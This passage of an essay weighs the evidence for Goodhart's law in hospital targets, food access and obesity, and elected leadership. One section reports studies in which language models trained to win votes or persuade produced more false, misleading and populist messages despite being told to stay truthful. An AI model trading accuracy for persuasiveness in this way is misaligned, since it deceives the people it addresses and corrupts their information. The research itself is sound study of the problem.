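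How deaths are counted also matters. If hospitals send dying patients home sooner, deaths after discharge rise even though nobody dies any earlier. Some of this may have happened, since Khera and colleagues report that deaths in hospital from heart failure fell from 4.3% to 3.5% between 2006 and 2014. When Wadhera and colleagues instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the penalty for any of the three conditions. However, the extra deaths they did find were mainly among people who weren't readmitted. This could be because hospitals were turning away patients who needed a bed, or because more patients were going home to die.

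Both studies follow the whole country over time, so they have no comparison group of hospitals exempt from the policy. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, comes closer to one by comparing hospitals where the penalty created stronger incentives with hospitals where it created weaker ones. He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty, along with a fall in heart-attack deaths. In an earlier working paper with the same title, he separates better treatment from changes in whom hospitals admitted. He attributes about half of the improvement to better care, so much of the rest probably came from hospitals becoming more selective about admissions.

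The best evidence suggests that the penalty helped heart attack patients, even though hospitals partly gamed it. It is unclear whether the penalty harmed heart failure patients. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, a later Australian study, calls the debate "ongoing".

### England's four-hour target

In 2004 England's health service told its emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a figure it lowered to 95% in 2010. The target applied regardless of how ill a patient was. Managers could lose their jobs for missing it, and at one point the fine for a patient who stayed longer than four hours was about twice what a hospital earned for treating one. A target like this, with such penalties, seems likely to produce the strong form of Goodhart's law.

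Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. Staff plainly worked to the clock, and more than a tenth of patients left in the last ten minutes before the deadline. The researchers had no national data from before 2004 and no hospitals without the target, so they built a baseline from the shape of the data:

1. They assumed that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours or after about six and a half.
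2. They fitted a smooth curve through those patients to estimate how long everyone in between would have waited without a deadline.
3. They did the same for admissions and deaths, adjusting for the fact that patients who would have waited longer tend to be sicker.

By this method, the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average and raised their chance of admission by 12%. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders. These patients got a bed before the deadline but no measurable increase in treatment or time on the ward, yet the hospital still charged the government for their admission. Falsification was rarer, and the researchers estimate that staff misrecorded less than 1% of waiting times.

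Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among patients affected by the four-hour target. Most of this benefit lasted, with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points at 30 days and 0.3 at a year. The reduction after a year was only about 3% in relative terms, mainly because more people die over a year than over a month. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers worked, estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13 (*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, 2020).

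Gruber and colleagues made two comparisons to find out whether speed or admission saved these patients. The target cut waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses but didn't increase their admissions more than other patients', and their deaths fell most. When wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions but cut waits about as much, and the effect on deaths was about the same. Both results suggest that speed, rather than the placeholder admissions, saved patients. The gains were largest for conditions in which minutes matter, such as sepsis and stroke, and absent for several cancers. The researchers acknowledge in an article for VoxEU that this evidence about the mechanism isn't causal.

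The estimate also depends on two other assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the patients staff hurried through were similar to those they didn't. The two groups matched on age and on how many came by ambulance, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimate understate the benefit. The second is that staff didn't take time from patients with quick problems to treat those near the deadline. When many people were close to four hours, new arrivals likely to need a long visit waited longer, but those likely to need a short one did not.

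This proxy helped relative to its baseline, but the baseline is narrow. It describes the same departments, with the same staff and computers, operating briefly without the deadline, rather than English emergency care before 2004. The target probably did well because the easiest honest way to meet it was to see people sooner, which was good for the sickest patients, and the dishonest ways mostly increased spending rather than deaths.

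The result also comes from years when most hospitals were roughly meeting the target. By December 2019, hospitals dealt with only 79.8% of patients in time, and the government was considering replacing the target. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued against abolishing it, citing a study of two years of English records that linked long waits for a bed to more deaths.

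## Food access and obesity

In Sohl-Dickstein's own health example, access to nutrient-rich food leads to an obesity epidemic. This is harder to test than the effects of a heart drug, because researchers can't randomly assign some countries to have a larger food supply.

The proxy is also unclear. "Access to nutrient-rich food" could mean how many calories are available per person in a country, how cheap food is, how near people live to a good shop, or how much protein, fibre and vitamins the food contains. These can change separately. For example, calories can get cheaper while fresh vegetables get more expensive.

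### Calories per person

The best support for the example comes from data on calories. *Increased food energy supply as a major driver of the obesity epidemic* (Vandevijvere, Chow and colleagues, 2015) compared surveys of body weight in 69 countries, taken at least four years apart, with United Nations estimates of the food available per person. Food energy and average weight both rose in 56 countries. In 45 of those, the extra food was more than enough to explain the extra weight, according to a model in which permanently eating an extra 24 kilocalories (kcal) a day eventually adds about 1 kg.

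An increase in food supply can easily be large enough to explain the weight gain. The US food supply provided about 770 kcal more per person per day in 2004 than in 1972. If Americans had eaten all of it, the model implies that they would have become 32 kg heavier on average. Much of it went to waste, and the supply figures don't subtract food that people throw away at home. Across all 69 countries, larger increases in supply were associated with larger weight gains, but within income groups, the association was statistically significant only in the rich countries. Some of the surveys are also poorly matched. For example, China's first survey covered people aged 20 to 45, and its second covered people aged 35 to 74.

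The main rival explanation is that people move less. *Update on the Obesity Epidemic* describes a theory that machines reduced the energy people needed between 1910 and 1960, but people ate less to match, so obesity stayed fairly stable. In the 1960s and 1970s, according to the theory, people began taking in more energy than they used. *Economic development, urbanization, technological change and overweight* cites estimates that Americans' energy use fell between 1965 and 1975 but held fairly steady while obesity was rising fast. This suggests food was the main cause in the United States, although Vandevijvere and colleagues think inactivity probably matters more in some other countries, such as China.

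The effect of extra calories also depends on how much food a country already has. The table converts some of the figures from Vandevijvere and colleagues to kilocalories per person per day.

| Country | Period | Supply at the start, compared with needs | Change in supply | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 1992–2006 | 245 too few | +382 | Rose |
| Peru | 1991–2009 | 209 to spare | +395 | Rose |
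| United States | 1972–2004 | 712 to spare | +768 | Rose |
| Turkey | 1993–2003 | 1,733 to spare | −144 | Rose |

Seventeen of the 69 countries started with less food energy than their people needed. Food supply and average weight both rose in 15 of them, where the weight gain was probably good for most people. Turkey had such a large food surplus that people could keep gaining weight while the supply shrank.

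### Food aid as an experiment

A Mexican programme gave very poor rural households either a basket of food or cash. *Cash and in-Kind Transfers Lead to Excess Weight Gain* (Leroy, Gadsden and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that randomly assigned 208 communities to one of four groups: food baskets with nutrition lessons, food baskets without lessons, cash with nutrition lessons, or no aid.

The researchers followed 3,010 women for 23 months. Women without aid gained roughly 800 g. Those in the food-basket communities gained 550 g more, and those in the cash communities gained 420 g more. The effect depended heavily on a woman's body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). A BMI of 25 or more counts as overweight and 30 or more as obese. Among women who were already obese, the food basket added 980 g and the cash added 670 g. The researchers found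 no effect among women with a BMI below 25.

For the obese women, this comes close to demonstrating the strong form. The trial had a proper baseline, and better access to food made a weight problem worse than it would have been without the programme. But weight is only part of health. FoodNavigator-USA's *Mexican food program reduces poverty* (2010) reports that an earlier paper on the programme found households also ate more fruit, vegetables and micronutrients. A woman who is a kilogram heavier but gets more vitamins could be more or less healthy overall, and we can't tell which from the weight results.

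Aid doesn't always cause weight gain, either. *Oportunidades Program Participation and Body Mass Index, Blood Pressure, and Self-Reported Health* (Fernald, Hou and Gertler, 2008) examined another Mexican programme, which paid poor families if they went for regular health checks. After three and a half to five years, 20.3% of adults in the programme were obese, compared with 25.3% of a group who had not yet joined. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because the researchers recruited the comparison group later and had to adjust for differences between the groups.

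A programme in Guatemala had opposite effects on mothers and their children. In *PROCOMIDA, a Food-Assisted Maternal and Child Health and Nutrition Program*, Leroy, Olney and Ruel (2019) randomly assigned 120 areas to six groups. Some families received a full ration of 269 kcal per person per day, others a reduced ration of 152 kcal, and others no family ration. Mothers and young children in all five aid groups also received their own supplement, along with health lessons.

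Mothers who got the full ration and a corn–soy supplement weighed 0.5 to 0.65 kg more than those in the comparison group at almost every check over two years, though some of these differences were only marginally significant. The same package reduced stunting (being too short for one's age) by 11.1 percentage points among two-year-olds. Because about half of the region's young children were stunted, this large benefit probably outweighed the harm to mothers, even though nearly half of the region's women were already overweight or obese.

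The different ration sizes also allow a rough comparison of levels of pressure. At four of the seven checks, mothers on the reduced ration were heavier by about as much as mothers on the full ration, so a smaller ration might have done little to limit mothers' weight gain.

### Nearness and price

Since 2011, one US government program has awarded nearly $200 million to attract grocers to "food deserts", areas where healthy groceries are scarce or expensive. *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (Allcott, Diamond and colleagues, 2019) tested whether new supermarkets change what people eat. The study tracked the grocery purchases of up to 61,000 households a year between 2004 and 2016, while 6,721 supermarkets opened across the country, and scored those purchases on a version of the government's index of healthy eating.

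A new supermarket nearby raised the score of the poorest quarter of households by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. The richest quarter scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the poorest and had on average 0.44 more supermarkets in their postal area. Access to supermarkets therefore explains at most 0.02 × 0.44 / 0.56, or about 1.5%, of the gap in scores. The effect was small because people were already driving to supermarkets. Even households in areas without one bought 85% of their groceries from supermarkets, and a new supermarket mostly took customers from its rivals.

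Prices mattered a little more. Using a model of shopping habits, Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving poor households the same prices and products as rich ones would close about 10% of the gap in how healthy their groceries are. They attribute the rest to differences in what people want to buy. The richest quarter of households would pay $1.14 per 1,000 kcal to have the healthiest diet instead of the least healthy, and the poorest quarter would pay $0.43. They estimate that a subsidy of $11 billion a year would get low-income households to buy groceries as healthy as those of high-income households.

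So bringing supermarkets closer was nearly useless from the start, and making healthy food cheaper would probably improve diets. The study measured groceries rather than health and left out restaurant meals, but it gives no evidence that better access to healthy food makes people fat.

### What the food is made of

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested the effect of the food itself. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The ultra-processed diet was made mostly of industrial products containing cheap ingredients, additives and little whole food. Both diets offered about 5,400 kcal a day, roughly twice what people needed, and the researchers matched the meals for calories, sugar, salt and fibre, among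 other things. Participants could eat as much or as little as they liked.

They ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg. On the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

Both diets gave people free and almost unlimited food within easy reach, yet people lost weight when that food was unprocessed. This fits poorly with Sohl-Dickstein's example.

The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so the ultra-processed food wasn't simply tastier. They ate it 17 kcal a minute faster, perhaps because it was softer. Excluding drinks, it also had about 85% more calories per gram. It contained slightly less protein, and people may have kept eating until they had enough protein, though Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half the difference in calorie intake. Outside a hospital, price would add to these effects. Ingredients for a week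 of ultra-processed meals at 2,000 kcal a day cost $106, compared with $151 for the unprocessed ones.

Some of the weight change over the two weeks was probably water, since people ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet. Under the 24-kcal rule, eating an extra 508 kcal a day for years would eventually add about 21 kg, but intake on the ultra-processed diet was already falling by about 25 kcal each day. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* advises caution in using the trial to predict long-term weight. Studies that follow people for longer mostly find the same link with obesity, but *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy* points out that people who eat a lot of these foods may also smoke more, exercise less and have lower incomes.

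A longer trial suggests that nutrient quality matters too. In *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, 55 overweight or obese adults tried two diets that both followed British healthy-eating guidelines. They lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet, and even on the ultra-processed diet they lost 1% rather than gaining weight.

### Appetite and sales

The usual biological explanation for overeating is that human appetites evolved when food was scarce. People who ate a lot of food, especially fat and sugar, whenever they could would have been more likely to survive the next shortage. The same appetite would lead people to eat too much where food is always plentiful.

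This is plausible but hard to test, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the hospital volunteers ate less than they needed when they had unlimited unprocessed food. Appetite seems to limit intake reasonably well with some foods and badly with others. Appetite also varies between people. *The obesity epidemic*, a review of research on genes and the food environment in rich countries, notes that people of all weights became heavier but the heaviest gained the most. We would expect this if some people inherit appetites that respond more strongly to the same food.

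Food companies have an incentive to find products that people overeat. A company that tests many recipes and keeps the best sellers will tend to favor cheap food that people eat quickly and in large amounts, even if nobody at the company wants customers to gain weight. Sales figures are an inflated measure of how well these products serve customers, because each extra helping counts as a success whether or not the customer needed it. They also don't measure health, so little besides regulation and customers who notice the harm keeps a company from sacrificing it.

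How deliberately companies do this is less certain. Hall and colleagues cite several writers who suggest that companies engineer ultra-processed foods to be unnaturally appealing. The volunteers in Hall's study didn't report finding the food more appealing, but people may not notice what makes them eat more.

### Hunger, obesity and the new drugs

In the newest global figures, hunger is falling slowly while obesity is rising. *UN report* (2026), the World Health Organization's summary of a study by five UN agencies, estimates that 645 million people were hungry in 2025, or 7.8% of the world's population, down from 8.6% in 2022. Adult obesity rose from 12.1% in 2012 to 16.2% in 2024. About 150 million children under five are still stunted, and anaemia among women is getting worse.

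Obesity has spread even though some 2.69 billion people, nearly a third of the world, can't afford a healthy diet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much access to nutrient-rich food caused the spread. Obesity is also no longer mainly a problem of rich countries. The World Obesity Federation's *World Obesity Atlas 2026*, partly funded by two makers of weight-loss drugs, reports that most school-age children with obesity live in middle-income countries. *Rising rural body-mass index is the main driver* (Bixby, Bentham and colleagues, 2019) attributes most of the worldwide rise in adult BMI to rural areas rather than cities. Some of that rise may be recovery from undernutrition, since average BMI also goes up when thin people get enough to eat.

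Obesity in the United States may have started to fall. Gallup polls found that a record 39.9% of adults were obese in 2022 and 36.4% in 2026, according to The News International's *GLP-1 drugs cut US obesity from 39.9% to 36.4%* (2026). Scott (2026), in *GLP-1 Drug Use Triples In Two Years As American Obesity Rate Falls*, reports that the share of adults taking GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite, for weight loss rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. Gallup's article, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026), reports that 15% of adults have now tried them.

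This evidence does not establish the headline claim that the drugs "cut" obesity. For the drugs alone to produce a fall of 3.5 percentage points, nearly a third of current users would have had to drop below the obesity threshold. That is possible, but there is no comparison group to test whether the drugs caused the fall. Cuno-Booth (2026), in *Kennedy Distorts Stat in Celebrating Obesity Drop*, also points out that a fall of about this size appears in one poll and was spread over several years, not a single year as the US health secretary had said.

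If the drugs are responsible, they will have reduced obesity without making food scarcer or more expensive. The point at which more food starts to do harm would then depend partly on people's appetites, which medicine can change.

### Is health below its baseline?

More food has had very different effects in different places, as the table shows. The verdicts are judgements, because none of these studies measured overall health.

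| Place and period | Main gain | Main harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger, 1992–2006 | More food where there had been too little | Probably small for most people | Very likely helped |
| Guatemala, 2011–2015 | 11.1 points less stunting | Mothers about 0.6 kg heavier | Probably helped overall |
| Rural southern Mexico, 23 months of aid | More fruit, vegetables and micronutrients | Obese women up to 1 kg heavier | Unclear, and possibly harmful for obese women |
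| United States, 1972–2004 | Small, since supply already exceeded needs | Widespread excess weight | Probably past the turning point |

People worldwide are almost certainly healthier than they would be if nobody had tried to make food more plentiful, which is the natural baseline. Famines kill far fewer people than they did a century ago, partly because of bigger harvests, better transport and relief. Obesity does serious harm, but the strong form of Goodhart's law would hold only if that harm cancelled out all of those gains.

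In rich countries since about 1970, the extra calories have probably done more harm than good, because most people already had enough. This makes health worse than it could have been, which is an ideal loss. It doesn't show that health is worse than if these countries had never pursued plentiful food, which would be an actual loss.

A critic could reasonably set the baseline at 1972 instead and judge only the increase since then. The strong form might hold for Americans on that basis. To show that it does, we would need to know how healthy Americans would be today with the food supply of 1972 and modern medicine. Comparing Americans' health at the two dates isn't enough, since people now live longer partly because of better treatment and less smoking.

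Even then, access to nutrient-rich food wouldn't be the proxy that did the damage. Aid agencies and health officials pursued it most directly, and their efforts mostly helped or made little difference, apart from some added weight among people who were already heavy. Food companies pursued sales much harder and for longer, and what they sold was often cheap and high in calories. Sohl-Dickstein's example would be more convincing if it named food sales as the proxy.

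## Poll support and the quality of leaders

In Sohl-Dickstein's political example, using popular support as a proxy for good leadership produces leaders whose main skill is manipulating public opinion. The baseline is easier to describe than in the food example, because people deliberately write constitutions that require leaders to win popular support to gain power. Without this proxy, governments would take and keep office whether or not the public wanted them.

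Pursuing support can affect who gets power and what they do with it. Voters may choose a gifted speaker over a better administrator. Even a good administrator who wins may delay a necessary but unpopular repair until after the next election.

### Choosing the popular policy against better information

Economists call it pandering when a leader chooses a policy because it is popular, despite knowing that another would be better. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) model a leader who chooses between two policies in each of two terms, with an election in between. Each time, voters think one policy is more likely to be right, but the leader knows which one is. She probably shares the voters' aims, but she may want the opposite of what is good for them, and they can't tell whether she does.

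Suppose a leader must decide whether to cut fuel tax. Voters think there is a 70% chance that the cut is right, and an 80% chance that any given leader shares their aims. They won't find out before the election whether the decision was right, so they can judge the leader only by what she chose.

If leaders followed their own judgement, 62% of them would choose the popular policy: 56% who share the voters' aims and know that the policy is right, and 6% who don't share those aims and know that it is wrong. So 56 in 62, or 90%, of the leaders who choose the popular policy share the voters' aims, compared with only 63% of those who choose the unpopular one. An untried challenger has an 80% chance of sharing the voters' aims, so sensible voters re-elect a leader who chose the popular policy, cutting the tax, and replace one who didn't.

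Suppose the leader shares the voters' aims and knows that the tax cut is a mistake. If she values a second term more than avoiding that mistake, she cuts the tax anyway. A leader with bad aims also cuts it, so the voters can't tell from the cut which kind of leader they have.

The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two. Maskin and Tirole's baseline is an official who never faces an election, such as a judge.

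| Chance that a leader shares voters' aims | Chance that the popular policy is right | No election | Election, leader cares little about office | Election, leader cares a lot about office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.60 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| 60% | 70% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The pressure here is how much the leader wants to stay in office. In the top row, a little pressure helps, because elections remove some leaders with bad aims and the rest still use their judgement. Too much pressure makes the result worse than having no election, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Leaders' behaviour doesn't change as the value of office rises until a second term matters more to them than the decision, and then they all start pandering at once.

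The other two rows show that pandering isn't always harmful. If the popular policy is more likely to be right than a leader is to share the voters' aims, a leader who always follows opinion does better than one who never has to consider it.

Voters may also find out before the next election whether the leader's first decision was right. Maskin and Tirole show that if this is likely enough, even a selfish leader who badly wants to stay in office will make the right decision in her first term. The expected total in the fuel-tax example is then 1.80, higher than any figure in its row. Elections are therefore most likely to do harm when a policy's results take longer than a term to appear.

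The discussion so far has assumed that the leader knows the right answer without effort. If finding it takes effort, an elected leader has less reason to try, because she could lose her job by acting on what she learns. She has more reason to pay for polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are better suited to technical decisions, though they admit that their model may exaggerate the problem. It assumes that learning what the public believes doesn't help a leader work out what is best for the public, which is often untrue.

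Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a related model in 2001, in which voters are unsure how well informed a leader is rather than whose side she is on. Suppose again that the popular policy has a 70% chance of being right. A perfectly informed leader would choose it 70% of the time, while one who follows advice that is right 80% of the time would choose it only 62% of the time. Choosing the popular policy therefore makes any leader look slightly better informed.

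If that second leader's advisers recommend the unpopular policy, it has a 63% chance of being right, so the voters would do better if she followed the advice. She may still reject it to protect her reputation. A 2011 Stanford GSB article on this line of research summarizes her reasoning as "When in doubt, do the popular thing." But the 2001 model doesn't always predict pandering. An unpopular policy can sometimes improve a leader's chances of reelection, whether it serves the public interest or harms it.

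### Paying for relief and neglecting prevention

The problem these models describe can arise in preparing for natural disasters, because voters may wait many years to see the benefit. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US data on disasters and government spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparation.

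They estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage. At that rate, a president who moved $10 million from preparedness to relief would expect to gain votes but would add about $150 million to future damage. The estimate is an average, though, and the most useful flood defences probably get built first, so the next dollar may prevent less than $15 of damage.

Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters' behaviour leads the government to spend too little on preparedness. This is good evidence of an ideal loss, since a better policy was available and the pursuit of votes discouraged it. It isn't evidence of an actual loss, because it doesn't show how much a government that didn't need votes would spend on preparedness. Such a government might build more flood defences, but it would also have less reason to help people after a flood.

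### Populists in office

Elections can also choose the wrong people, because skill at persuasion wins candidates more support than their ability to govern warrants. As with other proxies, this makes elections worse than picking candidates at random only if the most persuasive candidates tend to govern worse than average.

*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) counts leaders as populist if they centre their politics on a struggle between "the people" and "the elites" and claim to be the only true representative of the people. The researchers searched 770 academic works for descriptions of 1,482 leaders who had governed 60 countries since 1900, and found 51 populists, split about evenly between left and right.

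On average, the populists spent eight years in power over their careers, and other leaders spent four. To estimate the populists' economic effect, the researchers built a "doppelgänger" for each country, a weighted mix of other countries whose economic output had followed the same path over the previous 15 years. The real country began to fall behind its doppelgänger within two or three years of a populist taking office, and after 15 years its output per person was about 10% lower.

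Populists often come to power after a crisis, which could have caused the slow growth by itself. Comparing each country with its doppelgänger accounts for this fairly well, because the two groups had banking crises about equally often. In the five years before a populist took over, 37.5% of the countries had a banking crisis, compared with 38.1% of the doppelgängers and 20.3% of all the countries available for comparison. When the researchers repeated the analysis on countries where no populist had come to power, pretending that one had, the average gap was only a quarter to a third as large.

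Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, tested one of the study's simpler comparisons, in which growth was 0.73 percentage points a year lower over the 15 years after a populist took office. The estimate stayed about the same when they changed which periods of rule they counted and when each began. When they added the years from 1915 to 1945, which the original analysis left out, the estimate shrank to 0.53 points and could be due to chance. Populist leaders therefore probably do reduce growth, but the size of the effect depends on the period studied.

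It is unclear how much this supports Sohl-Dickstein, because he is worried about leaders who excel at winning support, and populists are only some of them. Funke and colleagues classify Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair as non-populists, so the non-populist group includes several of the most effective political communicators of the past 50 years.

The populists' long careers are also an imperfect measure of their support. Of the 58 periods of populist rule that had ended by 2020, only 20 ended through an election or a term limit. The rest ended in resignation, impeachment, military takeover or death. Courts and the press also tended to lose freedom under populists, which may have helped some leaders stay in power after losing public support.

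Finally, most of the leaders in the comparison group also had to win votes. The 10% gap therefore measures the harm from one way of winning support compared with others. It does not directly show what would happen if leaders didn't need support at all.

### Using polls to change the message

Sohl-Dickstein's leaders manipulate public opinion, whereas leaders in the pandering models follow it. In *Politicians Don't Pander*, Jacobs and Shapiro argue that manipulation better describes American politics. In their account, politicians mostly choose policies that they and their party's activists want, then use polls and focus groups to find the wording most likely to win public support. They quote the political consultants Frank Luntz and Dick Morris, who worked for opposite parties, admitting that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program" but to reshape the argument for it.

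One of their examples is the impeachment of President Bill Clinton, which about two-thirds of Americans opposed throughout 1998 and early 1999. House Republicans impeached him even after losing seats in the 1998 election, and neither chamber allowed a vote on the milder punishment the public preferred.

If Jacobs and Shapiro are right, poll support has become a less reliable proxy for the quality of leaders. A leader can raise her support by governing better or by changing what people think of how she governs, and the second may be easier. Manipulating opinion, like altering pupils' marks, does harm only indirectly, by taking up time that leaders would have spent governing or by protecting bad policies that voters would otherwise have punished.

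Manipulation often fails, however. Public support for Clinton's health-care plan fell by about 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, despite a campaign the White House had designed using polls. Jacobs and Shapiro find that crafted messages work better against a new proposal than for one, because opponents only need to make people anxious about change. They also doubt that politicians can change people's basic values much. They want politicians to follow public opinion more closely, so they think the proxy has too little influence on policy rather than too much.

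Jacobs and Shapiro's evidence comes largely from two political fights of the 1990s, and a review titled *Do politicians pander?* interprets the same cases differently. It argues that public opinion restrained politicians more than Jacobs and Shapiro admit, and that politicians could ignore the public partly because voters knew so little about policy. It adds that politicians might be unable to follow public opinion more closely, since voters often want contradictory things. For example, a majority may want lower taxes, more spending and a smaller deficit, which no leader can deliver all at once.

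### Language models trained to win votes

Nobody can make a real politician want votes twice as much and then record what changes. Researchers can do something similar with a language model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write campaign statements that would win votes:

1. The model received the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote two statements on the candidate's behalf.
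2. Twenty simulated voters, each played by another language model with its own life story, chose the statement they preferred.
3. The researchers trained the model on the statement that most of the voters chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.
4. They tested the trained model against the untrained one on 1,024 new candidates, and a further language model checked each statement for false claims.

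They ran the same experiment with sales pitches for products and with social media posts about news articles. In all three tasks, they instructed the models to stay truthful. The table shows the results for the version that used the audience's comments. A gain of 3 points means that the trained model won 53% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
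|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The untrained model is a proper baseline, and truthfulness ended below it in five of the six rows. If the goal is truthful messages, this is the strong version of Goodhart's law. Most of the changes are small, though. In the election task, training added 13 to 15 false statements per thousand. The most dramatic figure in the paper's summary, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. On social media, Llama became both more popular and more truthful.

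The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from the Llama model and the second from the Qwen model.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated voters who had only an age, a sex, an income and similar details instead of a life story. Training still won votes, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. Populist language increased in both models with both kinds of voter, by about 10% on average with the first kind of voter and 19% with the second. Training for votes therefore seems to encourage "us against them" rhetoric more reliably than lying, at least among simulated voters.

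Real voters might react differently, since they can check a candidate's claims and punish lying. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't show whether the same would be true of campaign statements.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran their political experiments with people instead of simulated voters. They also found that training chatbots to be more persuasive made the chatbots' claims less accurate. El and Zou's result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of simulated voters, although persuading someone about an issue isn't the same as winning their vote.

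Campaigns may soon be able to optimise for votes much harder. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. A party that tested thousands of messages on simulated voters and sent only the most persuasive ones would select for persuasion far harder than any speechwriter could. These experiments show that optimising for votes can damage the information voters receive, but none measured how well the winning candidates would govern, so they don't show that it produces worse leaders.

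### Winning elections and staying popular

"The most support" can mean winning an election or having the highest possible approval rating at all times. The second is much harder. A candidate needs more votes than anyone else on one day, and extra votes are of little use. A leader who tries to maximise approval has to please people every week, and no rating is high enough to stop.

Suppose a new government with 55% approval raises taxes to repair its hospitals, and its approval drops to 40%. If the hospitals are visibly better four years later, it may win the next election easily. A government that maximised its approval every month would not have raised them. The gap between elections gives voters time to see results, and in Maskin and Tirole's model, elected leaders behave best when voters have that time.

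American presidents seem to treat winning as the target, at least when they choose policies. According to Newswise, Canes-Wrone and Shotts found in 2004 that presidents follow public opinion most closely when they are about to seek re-election. Presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. This is probably because a very popular president can lose some support and still win, and a single popular decision is unlikely to save a very unpopular one. Jacobs and Shapiro also find that politicians respond to opinion mainly when a presidential election is near.

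The pressure on policy is therefore strong for a few months and weaker for the rest of the term, but the pressure on messages probably does not ease, since politicians use polls to choose their words throughout the term.

Even a gap of a few years may be too short. In one of Funke and colleagues' analyses, populists did no worse than other leaders for the first three years, which they note is close to a full term in many countries. Voters who judged a populist at the first opportunity would have seen an ordinary economic record, since most of the damage came later.

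### Compared with rule that needs no support

Maskin and Tirole's unelected official is a high baseline for judging democracy as a whole, because they assume that she comes from the same pool of candidates as an elected leader and is just as likely to share the public's aims. This assumption may be fair for a judge appointed by an elected government, but it is less plausible for a dictator who seized or inherited power. If a dictator had only a 50% chance of sharing the public's aims, the expected number of right decisions would fall from 1.6 to 1.0, below the 1.5 expected even from the pandering leader in the fuel-tax example.

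The evidence from real countries favours elections too. Daron Acemoglu and others (2019), cited by Funke and colleagues, estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20% in the long run. This is twice the estimated loss after 15 years under a populist. The two figures come from different countries and methods, so subtracting one from the other would be crude, but they give no reason to think that the risk of electing a populist cancels out the economic benefit of holding elections.

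Famine is an even clearer case. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has ever happened in a working democracy with a free press, because a government that faces voters and journalists would risk losing power if it let people starve. Democracies tend to be richer, which could explain part of the pattern. But India was very poor after independence in 1947, and it has had no famine on the scale of the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed millions under British rule. China's famine of 1959 to 1961, when officials had to meet grain targets rather than win votes, killed tens of millions. Voters who reward disaster relief and ignore preparedness may be short-sighted, but a government that wants their votes still has to provide relief.

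However, averages can hide rare catastrophes. Funke and colleagues' list of populists includes Adolf Hitler, whose party won more votes than any other in the German elections of 1932. Few populists become dictators, but one who does can cause more harm than a long series of ordinary bad governments. One can easily argue that in Germany after 1933, pursuing popular support ended in something far worse than the alternatives. Hitler abolished free elections within months of taking office, so much of what followed happened when voters could no longer remove him.

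For a single decision, the realistic alternative to an elected official is usually an appointed one in the same democracy. The strong form is most plausible in this comparison, particularly for technical matters with slow results. Some American states elect the regulators who oversee electricity companies and others appoint them. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that households pay less for electricity where voters choose the regulator. Lower bills could mean that elected regulators protect customers better, or that companies are spending too little on power lines that will fail in ten years, and the price alone can't show which.

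## Official targets: grain output and school test scores

Officials who never face voters usually have to satisfy their superiors, who often judge them by a number. In China in the late 1950s, that number was each county's grain yield. In American schools since the 1990s, it has often been the share of pupils who pass a test. Pursuing grain yields helped cause the deadliest famine in history, and pursuing test scores has helped some pupils and harmed others.

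### From yield targets to famine

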